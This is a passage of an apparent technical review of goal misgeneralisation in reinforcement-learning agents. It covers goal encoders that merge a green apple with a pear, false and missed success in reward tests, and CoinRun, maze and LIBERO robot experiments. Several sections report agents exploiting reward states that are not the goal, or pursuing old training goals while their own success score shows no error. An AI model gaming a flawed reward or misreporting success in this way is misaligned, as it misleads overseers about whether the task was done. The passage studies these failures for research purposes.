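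An encoder can keep separate attributes in separate parts of its vectors, but it needs suitable training data. Qian, You and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built such an encoder for a robot that pushes cups, with separate parts for shape, colour and position. In one stage of training, they took two pictures of objects that shared an attribute, such as colour, and swapped the parts of the pictures' vectors meant to hold that attribute. The decoder then had to redraw both original pictures, which it could do only if the swapped parts held nothing else that differed between the objects. In the fruit agent's data, any two fruits of the same colour are also of the same kind, so the decoder could redraw both pictures after a swap even if the colour parts also held the kind.

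### Why the encoder discards what a new goal needs

Colour and kind always go together in the fruit agent's training, so recording the kind as well as the colour doesn't help the encoder during training. If the encoder's vector has little room, or its training favours simple vectors, it may record only one of the two.

Objectives that reward the encoder only for telling the training goals apart make this worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises neural collapse, a finding about image classifiers. As training goes on, the network's features lose the differences between pictures of the same class, and the average features of the C classes settle at the corners of a regular figure with C − 1 dimensions. With two classes, that figure is a line segment, like the one from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the example. Neural collapse usefully removes the lamp from the representation, but it also removes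 every other difference within a class.

Attributes that never vary in training are also at risk. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider a classifier whose training pictures all come from one domain, such as X-rays. They describe its training as minimising

I(x;z) − β I(z;y),

where x is the picture, z its representation, y its label, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term penalises z for each bit of information it keeps about the picture, and the second rewards it for information about the label, with β setting the balance. The features that mark a picture as an X-ray are the same throughout training, and the theorem assumes that they are independent of the features that determine the label. Keeping them would therefore incur the penalty without earning any reward. Yang and colleagues prove that a representation which minimises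 this quantity, and still determines the label, contains no information about the domain. All the fruit agent's training goals were fruits, so its encoder might not record that a goal is a fruit at all, and a green tennis ball could get the pear's vector.

Their experiments compared an image network before and after fine-tuning on narrow datasets, such as slides of colon tissue. They used a detector that flags a picture if its features are far from those of the training pictures. With the detector set to catch 95% of pictures from other domains, its false-alarm rate, averaged over ten datasets, rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 25.4% after. For new classes from the same domain, the rate instead fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. So the network got better at distinctions that mattered for its task and worse at others. The theorem assumes that the network compresses its input as far as it can, which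 real networks may not do, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly.

How far this applies to a goal encoder depends on how the encoder is trained. An encoder trained only on the agent's rewards is most like a classifier, because its training only encourages it to keep information that helps with the training goals. Training by reconstruction encourages an encoder to keep both an object's colour and its kind, because it needs both to redraw the picture. But if the object covers only a few pixels, getting it wrong adds little to the reconstruction error. Contrastive training that pairs moments from the same episode can favour the wrong features. For example, if the tablecloth stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, it is a very good indicator of which moments belong together.

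When two attributes would work equally well, the encoder may keep the one that is easier to learn. Colour seems easier to learn than type of object, since averaging a few pixels is enough to tell red from green, while telling an apple from a pear requires detecting the fruit's outline. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, for example, an agent favoured an object with the familiar colour over one with the familiar shape.

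*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post that summarises a discussion at a summer school, conjectures that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training. A simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it, and training is more likely to find one of them. A commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. One of the post's examples fits this suggestion. An agent rewarded for chopping down trees at first chopped them regardless of how many were left. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, and the agent later learned to stop when six or fewer remained. It abandoned its simple rule because the rule reduced its reward. Going by colour never reduces the fruit agent's reward in training, so training doesn't push it to learn about kinds of fruit. The post's writers ran no experiments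 and call their ideas guesses.

### Causal confusion

Another explanation is that the learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with two networks that learn to drive by imitating a person. Only one of them can see the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both do well on the training data, but the network that sees the dashboard doesn't drive well on the road, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

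More information can therefore make an agent perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that compared two networks, one of which was also given the car's past positions. That network predicted the expert's actions better, but when it drove the car, it covered only a little over half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar problem in learning goals. In three robot tasks, systems that learned what people wanted from their choices between pairs of behaviours often relied on the wrong features, even after many comparisons.

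On this account, the fruit agent's encoder wrongly encodes colour as all that makes something the right fruit, leaving out the kind of fruit. The comparison with the brake light is imperfect, because the light is never a reason to brake, while the colour in the goal picture is part of what the user wants. Also, a car that brakes by mistake turns on the light, which causes it to keep braking, while the agent's actions don't change the goal picture.

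Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute such failures to limited data, or models too simple to represent the expert's behaviour, together with a shift between the situations in training and those the learner later gets into. They deny that the problem is causal, because the learner could observe every relevant variable in the setups that de Haan and colleagues studied. Plain imitation would therefore have found the right policy there, given unlimited data covering every situation. For the fruit agent, the coverage of the data matters much more than the amount. A few green apples among the training goals would begin to separate colour from kind of fruit, which a million more pictures of red apples and green pears would not do.

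Causal confusion concerns the training data, not the encoder, so an agent with no learned encoder could suffer from it too. If its designers gave the policy hand-written labels for kind and colour, the policy could still learn to use only the colour. This limits what causal confusion can explain. The data make colour and kind interchangeable, but the encoder's objective and structure determine whether both reach the policy. An encoder trained to reconstruct the same pictures might keep both attributes, and the policy could then learn to use either. Causal confusion also doesn't explain where the encoder places the blue plum, since no correlation in the training data links blue plums to anything.

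## Failing to recognise a goal that has been reached

Suppose a user asks the fruit agent for the red apple. The arm delivers the apple, then puts it back on the tray and starts again. The agent's policy selected the right fruit, but its success test did not detect the delivery. Pursuing a goal and recognising that it has been reached are separate abilities, and a bad goal encoder can damage both.

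A false success occurs when the success test accepts a state in which the agent has not reached the commanded goal, for example when it holds the pear and the user wanted the green apple. A missed success occurs when the test rejects a state in which the agent has reached the goal. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, define these errors for rewards computed from pictures. Let f(o) be the true state behind a picture o, S₊(g) the set of states that really count as reaching goal g, and Ô₊(g) the set of pictures that the test accepts. Then:

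- false success: o is in Ô₊(g), but f(o) is not in S₊(g)
- missed success: o is not in Ô₊(g), but f(o) is in S₊(g)

### The matching-factor reward

In DGRL, Islam and colleagues reward the agent according to the fraction of discrete codes, called factors, that match between the state and the goal. The learning algorithm computes this reward itself.

Suppose there are four factors. Pictures of the gripper holding a green pear get the codes (3,7,1,2), and pictures of it holding a green apple get (3,7,1,5). If the user asks for the pear and the agent picks up the apple, three of the four factors match and the reward is 0.75. This number is hard to interpret because every factor counts equally. If the mismatched factor records the kind of fruit, the agent has failed but still gets three quarters of the full reward. If it records the lighting, the agent may have succeeded completely despite a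 reward of only 0.75.

Now suppose the user asks for the green apple, but the encoder misreads the goal picture and gives it the pear's codes, (3,7,1,2). The policy therefore fetches the pear. The reward compares the fruit in the gripper with the same wrong codes, so the pear earns 1.0, while the green apple would have earned only 0.75. If the encoder confuses green apples with pears in every picture, including those from the agent's own camera, both fruits earn 1.0.

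Islam and colleagues note that a state and a goal are less likely to share codes by chance when there are more factors. If each factor took one of eight codes at random, the chance of a full match would be 1 in 8 with one factor and 1 in 4,096 with four. But adding factors doesn't prevent a collision between apple and pear if none of them records the kind of fruit, because that collision doesn't happen by chance.

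In the maze experiments, the matching-factor reward was only a bonus to encourage exploration. The environment still subtracted 1 point per step and gave 5 points at a goal, so the agent had another source of information about success. A large enough bonus could still mislead it. Suppose the agent gets the full bonus of 1 point at every step it spends in a wrong place where all the factors match, and the real goal is ten steps away with no matches in between. If it stays, it loses 1 point and gains 1 point per step, for a total of 0. If it walks to the goal, it loses 10 points and gains 5, for a total of -5, so it does better by staying.

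### The cosine-similarity reward

Islam and colleagues compared DGRL with an agent that used continuous vectors and received a bonus based on the cosine distance between state and goal. The corresponding similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(s,g) = φ(s)·φ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖φ(g)‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The colour-reliant encoder from the two-dimensional example put the pear at (0, 1) and the green apple at (0.1, 0.9), which gives a similarity of 0.994. An agent that brings the pear therefore gets almost the full reward, though a perfect match would earn slightly more. A success test with a threshold of 0.95 would accept both fruits. With discrete codes, the agent gets the full reward if both vectors map to the same codes, and otherwise loses at least one factor's share of it. If the encoder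 gives two goals exactly the same vector, the agent gets the full reward under both schemes.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors. The blue plum's vector, (3, 2.5), has a similarity of exactly 1 to (0.6, 0.5), although the two are far apart. If the encoder used length to represent something that mattered, such as the number of plums, this reward would not reflect it.

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, use the positive part of the cosine similarity as their reward, and compute it from the image features that the policy has learned. They therefore don't need a second image network, but if those features don't record the kind of fruit, the reward can't depend on it. They train the part that computes the similarity by showing it the state at the end of an episode and having it pick out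 the agent's goal from among decoys. The decoys are pictures the agent has already encountered. If none of them has shown a green apple, this training has never required it to distinguish green apples from pears.

### Effects on an agent that is still learning

Lin and colleagues tested which error does more harm, using a robot arm that learned to reach points in space. They started from a correct reward and flipped some of its values at random. The arm still learned the task when they turned a very large share of the positive rewards negative. When they turned negative rewards positive, performance fell sharply as the share increased. They explain that a false reward encourages the agent to return to where it received that reward, while a missed reward mostly slows learning, as long as the agent still gets some rewards for reaching the goal.

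Arithmetic probably explains part of the difference. Suppose the arm is at its goal in 10 of 1,000 steps. Flipping 5% of the negative rewards adds about 50 false successes to the 10 real ones. Flipping half the positive rewards leaves 5 real successes and no false ones.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in agents that follow written instructions in games. A reward that left out some of the real subgoals did less harm than one that included them all but also gave small one-time bonuses at wrong places on the map. They also trained agents with two kinds of reward from vision-language models, which score how well the agent's behaviour matches the instruction. These agents scored 49% and 41% lower than agents rewarded only for novelty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent told to grab a key and leave the room also received rewards for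 falling off cliffs.

These scores relied on cosine similarity. Huang and colleagues point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence but lead to very different outcomes. They also point out that the models gave high scores to behaviour that completed only part of an instruction. But these models compare behaviour with text, so the experiments show a weakness of similarity rewards rather than a fault in encoders of goal pictures.

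An encoder's errors also differ from random flips because they recur. If the wrong reward always appears in the same place, the agent can learn to go there. Recurring missed successes are also worse than random ones, because an agent whose encoder never matches any state to the goal earns nothing for reaching it. Hindsight relabelling partly solves this problem. Warde-Farley and colleagues give a relabelled goal a reward of 1, whatever the similarity score, so the agent can still learn from successes that the test would have missed. But the false rewards remain in episodes that keep their original goals.

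Lin and colleagues chose a reward that avoids false successes altogether but misses almost every real one. Their agent earns a positive reward only if the current picture is identical to the goal picture, which in practice happens only when they relabel the goal. After they balanced positive and negative rewards and filtered out probable missed successes, the agent came almost as close to its goals as one trained with the true reward, on tasks that included pushing a rope into a given shape. Agents rewarded for similarity between learned representations did worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the agents exploiting states that scored well but were not the goal. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

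### Effects on a trained agent

Once training is over, an error in the success test matters only if the test is still used, for example to stop the agent. If the test wrongly reports success, the agent stops in the wrong place, and another program may start its next task as if this one were complete. When the test misses a real success, the agent carries on and may undo what it has achieved.

Robots that navigate buildings sometimes stop at the wrong place and sometimes fail to recognise the right one. *AnyImageNav* (2026) describes an agent that searches for the place shown in a goal picture and accepts a place when its match score passes a threshold. In 15.0% of 174 failed episodes, the agent accepted a place that only looked like the goal, often because rooms had the same furniture or decoration. In another 7.5%, it reached the right area but rejected it. Raising the threshold would prevent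 some wrong acceptances but cause more wrong rejections. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) reports on 1,800 trials of an agent directed by a language model. In 17.7% of them, the agent stopped at a wrong target, on average 11 metres from the goal. In 9.6%, it came within 3 metres of the goal and then moved away.

The best evidence that new goals can cause this problem comes from *StopWatch* (2026), which tested an agent that learned to find objects by imitating an expert. When asked to find kinds of object that were not among its training goals, the agent came within 0.25 metres of one in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. According to the paper, the agent's search worked for new objects because the expert had searched in the same way for every object. But stopping required the agent to recognise the particular object, and each demonstration contained only one stop to learn from.

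The experimenters then gave the same agent a correct description, before each action, of whether the goal was in view and how far away it was. Success rose to 89%, and the agent no longer stopped at wrong objects. In another 5% of episodes it reached the goal but still failed, so it reached the goal in about 94% overall, up from 76%. Presumably, stopping at wrong objects had cut some of its earlier searches short. The improvement shows that the agent had lacked information about its goal, but not that a goal encoder had lost it. *StopWatch* attributes the failure to imitation training, which did not teach the policy to use knowledge already in its pre-trained vision-language model.

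### Why the agent's own measure can't reveal a collision

Suppose the success test also sees the goal only through its representation, so that its score is some function M(φ(s),φ(g)). If the green apple, g′, has the same representation as the pear, g, then for every state s

M(φ(s),φ(g′)) = M(φ(s),φ(g)).

An agent that delivers the pear in 95 out of 100 trials when asked for the pear would therefore also appear to succeed in 95 out of 100 when asked for the green apple, though someone who counted the fruit might find only 5 green apples. Running more trials would only make the wrong figure more precise, and changing the threshold would affect both goals' scores equally.

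The agent's own similarity score can reveal some other errors. If the encoder gives the blue plum a vector unlike that of any state the agent can reach, the score will stay low throughout the episode. A designer could notice this, and an agent could use it as a reason to refuse the goal. A collision produces a high score, which gives no sign of the error.

To detect a collision, the designer needs a measure that doesn't rely on the faulty representation, such as an object's position in the simulator or a person's judgement. Lin and colleagues measured the true distance to the goal at the end of each episode. Huang and colleagues compared the step at which the agent received its reward with the step at which it reached the goal. An early reward was a false success, and a late one indicated a missed success. They found many late rewards in a game with simple abstract graphics, and they think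 these graphics were too unlike the pictures the model had trained on. Islam and colleagues evaluated generalisation in the maze by counting the steps the agent needed to solve all the test goals, not by the fraction of matching factors.

An agent can be overconfident that it has reached its goal even without a known collision. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), an agent followed written directions through buildings it had not seen before. When it stopped, it gave an average probability of 0.955 that it was near the goal, but only 55.6% of the 5,284 stops were within 3 metres. Correcting the probabilities to match the observed rates made them more accurate, but it didn't help the agent recognise the goal, and it hardly changed how often the agent stopped more than 5 metres away.

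### Valuing one thing and pursuing another

An agent's estimate of how good a state is can also disagree with its actions. Langosco and colleagues studied this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the far right ignores coins placed elsewhere. Their agent had an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated its future reward, both using features from the same image network.

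The experimenters gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a separate analysis of which pixels affected the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the coin may still have had some influence.

In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, and the two never conflicted in training because the wall blocked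 the way.

A critic predicts future reward rather than judging whether the agent has arrived, so it is not quite a success test. This agent also had no goal input, so the experiment did not test goal encoders. It does show that a designer can't safely infer what an agent will pursue from what its critic values, even when the actor and critic use the same image features. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor might pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values.

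## What agents do when given goals they were not trained on

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation used agents without a goal input. These agents had to infer from the scene what would earn a reward, so their errors couldn't have come from misreading a command. The experiments still show which features a trained network relies on when several would have worked equally well in training. Recent tests of robots that follow written instructions are closer to the fruit agent's situation.

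### Agents that infer the goal from the scene

In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, worth 10 points, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to do so. The layout changes from level to level, but in training Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, against a wall. On test levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

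The same happened in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese that had always been in the upper right corner during training. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Agents also relied on location when the cheese had appeared in various places near the corner during training, so an agent can learn a substitute goal that doesn't perfectly match the intended one.

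In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on the goal's position. It was then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Occasionally it got stuck in a corner. Pursuing either yellow things or lines would have worked in training, so choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines.

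In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

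A goal input alone would probably not have prevented these errors. If the designers had shown the CoinRun agent a picture of a coin before every level, the picture would always have been the same, so the agent could have earned full reward without using it.

Dorn and colleagues, whose agents could receive only some goals as commands, report that the agents' choice of goal was often inexplicable. They tentatively explain it as "implicit goal conditioning", in which the scene itself acts as an unofficial command. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar influence on an agent controlled by a language model. When a locked door blocked the way to its goal in a grid world, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour.

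### Predicting the pursued goal from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most thorough measurements of which goals agents pursue. The agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 squares to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching it, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

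Of the 108 agents in the main comparison, 12 trained on one object throughout and 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

For the test, the experimenters put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for 27,600 episodes in all.

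Training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences between these objects. To test whether it did have them, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other. With such scores, the odds multiply. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring with odds of 3 to 1, and the blue ring over a black plus with odds of 2 to 1, it must choose the red cross over the black plus with odds of 6 to 1. An agent with haphazard preferences would break this rule. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of cases.

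Shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred the familiar colour, although both studies used the same learning algorithm. So even if colour seems easier to learn, it isn't safe to assume that the fruit agent would judge a green apple by its colour.

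Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For instance, after training on a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less if it had already trained on another red shape than if it had trained only on the red cross.

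### A model of how training shapes preferences

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their model gives every object a value equal to the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Reaching neither object has a value of 0. The probability of each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its value. During simulated training, the model raises the value of the training object and changes the values of other objects according to how similar they are to it.

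For an agent with one stage of training and no second object, the result is simple if all values start at 0. Let g list the features of the training object and x those of the new object, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent. Then

V(x) = (1/τ) × (x·Kg) / (g·Kg),

where K is a table that records how much training on one feature changes the value of another. The number τ limits how strongly an agent comes to value its training object. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the training object gets a value of 1/0.698, or about 1.43.

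For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted table gives g·Kg = 12.57. A blue cross has x·Kg = 7.87 and a red ring has 3.10, so their values are about 0.90 and 0.35. In a maze with both, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 50% of episodes, the red ring first in 29%, and neither in 21%. An agent trained on a red diamond should instead reach a blue diamond first in 38% of episodes and a red ring first in 41%. The preference switches from shape to colour because the fitted strength of "diamond" is 3.5, below the 4.5 for "red", while that of "cross" is 8.9.

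The model also explains why an old preference can block a new one. After training on a red diamond, an agent already gives a red cross a value of about 0.60. A second stage of training on the red cross has to add only 0.83 to reach 1.43, so it raises the value of crosses 58% as much as it would have without the first stage. This resembles a well-known effect in animal learning, in which an animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented with it.

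Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler versions to find out which parts of the history matter. The percentages below are the share of cases, again excluding near-ties, in which each version correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often.

| Information used by the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.7% |
| All training stages, ignoring their order | 87.1% |
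| All training stages, but training on one feature can't affect another | 84.2% |
| Only the last stage | 77.3% |

The last row shows that knowing the latest goal an agent trained on isn't enough to predict what it will do when given a new one. The order of the training stages made little difference overall, though it could matter a lot when the two training objects shared a feature.

These percentages come from the same agents that the experimenters used to fit the model. But when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the average prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Giving all three outcomes equal probability produces an error of 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

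Excluding the episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the full model's accuracy to 79.0%. Noise may explain part of this drop. An agent that reaches one object three times and the other once in 100 episodes appears to have a 75% preference for the first, though it has hardly pursued either. Brown and Young note that agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, though those trained on more different features pursued more of them. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences and still often fail to reach anything.

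In the fitted table, the strongest positive effect between two different features is between diamonds and circles, so an agent that trains on diamonds also comes to value circles, which never appeared in training. The experimenters drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, where the two shapes look rather alike, so the network may represent them in nearly the same way. That would resemble a near-collision in a goal encoder. But the table summarises behaviour, and the layers that choose actions could have produced the same pattern from quite different representations.

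The results show which features agents carry over from training. They usually can't show whether an agent disobeyed, because the agents received no commands and in most test mazes neither object was correct. Each agent trained from a single random starting point, with one type of network and in one kind of maze, so the ranking of features may not hold elsewhere.

### Robots that follow written instructions

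A vision-language-action model is a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket". The instruction is the goal observation, and the part of the network that reads it acts as the goal encoder. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

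High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence that a model can handle new goals. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks have the same instructions and objects as its training tasks, and differ only in small changes to the objects' starting positions. They altered the tasks more substantially and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. Success rates that had been above 90% nearly collapsed when the objects moved or the task changed. They highlight π0.5 as an exception because it still succeeded in 38% of episodes in the Goal suite after the objects had moved.

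Individual episodes suggest why. In one task, the robot arm was told to fetch a bottle of salad dressing. When the experimenters replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm still reached there and closed its gripper. When they left the dressing in place but replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm fetched the dressing almost exactly as before.

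None of these three changes shows what happens when a user asks for a different object on the table. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LIBERO-Plus* by keeping the scene the same and changing the requested object to another one in it, for instance from alphabet soup to butter. Success fell nearly to zero. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the arm carried out the original task.

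That closely resembles the fruit agent bringing a pear when its user asks for a green apple, except that "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" was one of the original tasks, in another scene. Only the combination of this instruction with this scene was new. The encoder could have learned the instruction in the other scene and read it correctly in this one, while the policy ignored the encoder's output.

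Fei and colleagues similarly conclude that the models tend to ignore language and rely on fixed links between what the camera shows and what the arm should do. When they left the instructions blank, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object suite. Zhou and colleagues also blame memorisation, and a benchmark that lets models score well by memorising.

### Why the robots could ignore their instructions

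Two later experiments help explain where these fixed links come from. *LangForce* (2026) trained one model with instructions and another that received only images. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) added its own method for handling instructions to π0 and replaced every test instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table gives success rates.

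| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only | π0 with the added method, told "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 5.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so a model can identify the task from the image alone. In the Goal suite, several tasks share the same scene, so a model can't identify the right one without a proper instruction. The fruit agent had the same problem with the blue tray.

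The table is good evidence that the data cause much of the problem. The model trained with instructions reached 97.4% on the Goal suite, so it could read and follow at least the training instructions when the scene didn't reveal the task. *LangForce* also found that, on two large sets of robot recordings outside LIBERO, a model without instructions fitted the demonstrated actions about as well as one with them. The shortcut may therefore also exist in more varied data, although a good fit to recorded actions doesn't show how a robot would behave.

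Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop only on the Long suite, whereas the other two experiments found by far the largest drop on the Goal suite. The models and training differed, but the Goal tasks share a scene, and it is hard to see how any model could choose the right task without an instruction.

When the instructions were rewritten in richer and more complex language, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of episodes on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. It probably did well on the Object suite because it could infer the task from the scene, not because it understood the language. On the Goal suite it needed the instruction, and it often failed when a familiar goal was reworded. The encoder might have misread a new wording of a goal from training, which would be the mildest kind of encoder error. Alternatively, the policy might have been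 unable to use a slightly unfamiliar vector from the encoder. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Agents can also fail when an instruction combines familiar tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both in turn. The arm made partial or irrelevant movements that resembled those in its training.

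### Old goals, aimless behaviour and correct generalisation

The clearest cases of an agent pursuing an old goal are the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level, the maze agent that goes to the corner, and the robot arm that fetches soup when asked for butter. Each competently does something that worked in training. Only the robot received a command, and it most likely fetched the soup because it ignored that command.

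The arm that closes on empty air is harder to classify. It repeats a trained movement but achieves no goal by doing so, unless "move the gripper to the usual spot" counts as one. The same is true of the fragments of movement that followed the combined instruction. Under the standard used for the fruit agent, which measures how often the agent completes the substitute task, both are capability failures, even though they come from the same habit of repeating what worked in training and so may not look random.

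Agents often generalised correctly when the new situation differed only modestly from training. For example, the CoinRun agent coped with new level layouts. Agents can also succeed with new kinds of goal, as the object-finding agent in *StopWatch* did about half the time. The two-object mazes are weaker evidence of whether agents generalise correctly, because there was usually no correct choice.

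The studies differ in how well they measured the pursued goal:

- Brown and Young measured it best. They recorded which object the agent reached and how often it reached neither, for every agent and every pair.
- Langosco and colleagues counted how often the CoinRun agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on its training levels instead. The two rates therefore don't divide up the outcomes of a single test.
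- The robot studies mainly measured success at the commanded task, and relied on selected episodes to show what the arm did instead. The evidence that it repeats old tasks is persuasive, but it doesn't give a rate.

The maze tests of DGRL have the same limitation as the robot studies. They count the steps agents took to reach the commanded goals, which doesn't show where else the agents went. LIBERO has an automatic success check for each task. After each failed episode, researchers could run the checks for the other tasks in the same scene to measure how often the robot had completed one of them instead.

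## Tests of whether the goal encoder is at fault

If the fruit agent brings a pear when its user asks for a green apple, the fault may lie in the goal encoder, the policy, or the agent's view of the tray. The arm can move the same way in all three cases, so watching it doesn't identify the fault. An experimenter has to change one part while keeping the others fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes.

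### Changing one part at a time

The most direct test is to replace the encoder's vector with a correct one. This can be done in a simulator, where the experimenter knows what each goal picture shows. If the agent then fetches the green apple, the encoder was at fault. If it still fetches the pear, something else is wrong, though the encoder may be faulty too.

A policy can only use vectors like those it trained on, so a correct vector in an unfamiliar format is useless to it. Experimenters therefore often train a new policy on the correct vectors. This measures how well the agent would have done if it had always had a perfect goal representation, which is slightly different from how well the original policy would do if given correct goals.

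If replacing the learned goal vectors with correct ones makes no difference, either the learned vectors were already good enough or the policy doesn't use the information the correct ones add. Making the vectors worse step by step can separate these explanations, because whether success falls shows whether the policy relied on the information that was removed.

Another test replaces a new goal's vector with a training goal's vector before it reaches the policy. Suppose the agent fails when its goal is a picture of the red apple under a yellow lamp. If it succeeds when given the vector of an old picture of the red apple, the encoder had misread the new picture. The green apple has no vector from training, but the experimenter can substitute the pear's. If the substitution never changes what the agent does, the policy is treating the two goals as the same. Comparing the two vectors then shows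 whether the encoder merged them or the policy ignored a difference.

Finally, the experimenter can make the same change to the state input. If a correct description of the tray fixes the problem and a correct goal vector doesn't, the agent was misreading the scene. This test also guards against a misleading null result by showing that the experiment can detect an improvement.

### Exact goal representations in mazes

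Sakib and colleagues replaced goal vectors, degraded them, and then changed the state input. They used mazes from OGBench, a standard collection of tasks for goal-conditioned agents. The agent controls a moving point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid, and learns from a fixed set of recorded journeys.

Sakib and colleagues started from the method of Park and colleagues, in which a network learns to represent a goal by its temporal distances from other states. In a maze, a program can calculate these distances exactly by searching outwards from a set of landmarks, one cell at a time. Sakib and colleagues used 256 landmarks, or 64 for the point, and trained agents with either these exact distance vectors or the learned vectors, keeping everything else the same.

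The comparison used two learning algorithms. CRL is the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues. GCIVL learns a value function and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Maze | Algorithm | Learned vectors | Exact vectors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
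| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to +10.5) |
| Four-legged, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to +1.1) |
| Four-legged, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to +6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | +6.4 (+1.5 to +11.4) |
| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | +19.5 (+5.4 to +33.7) |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | +7.6 (−18.8 to +34.1) |
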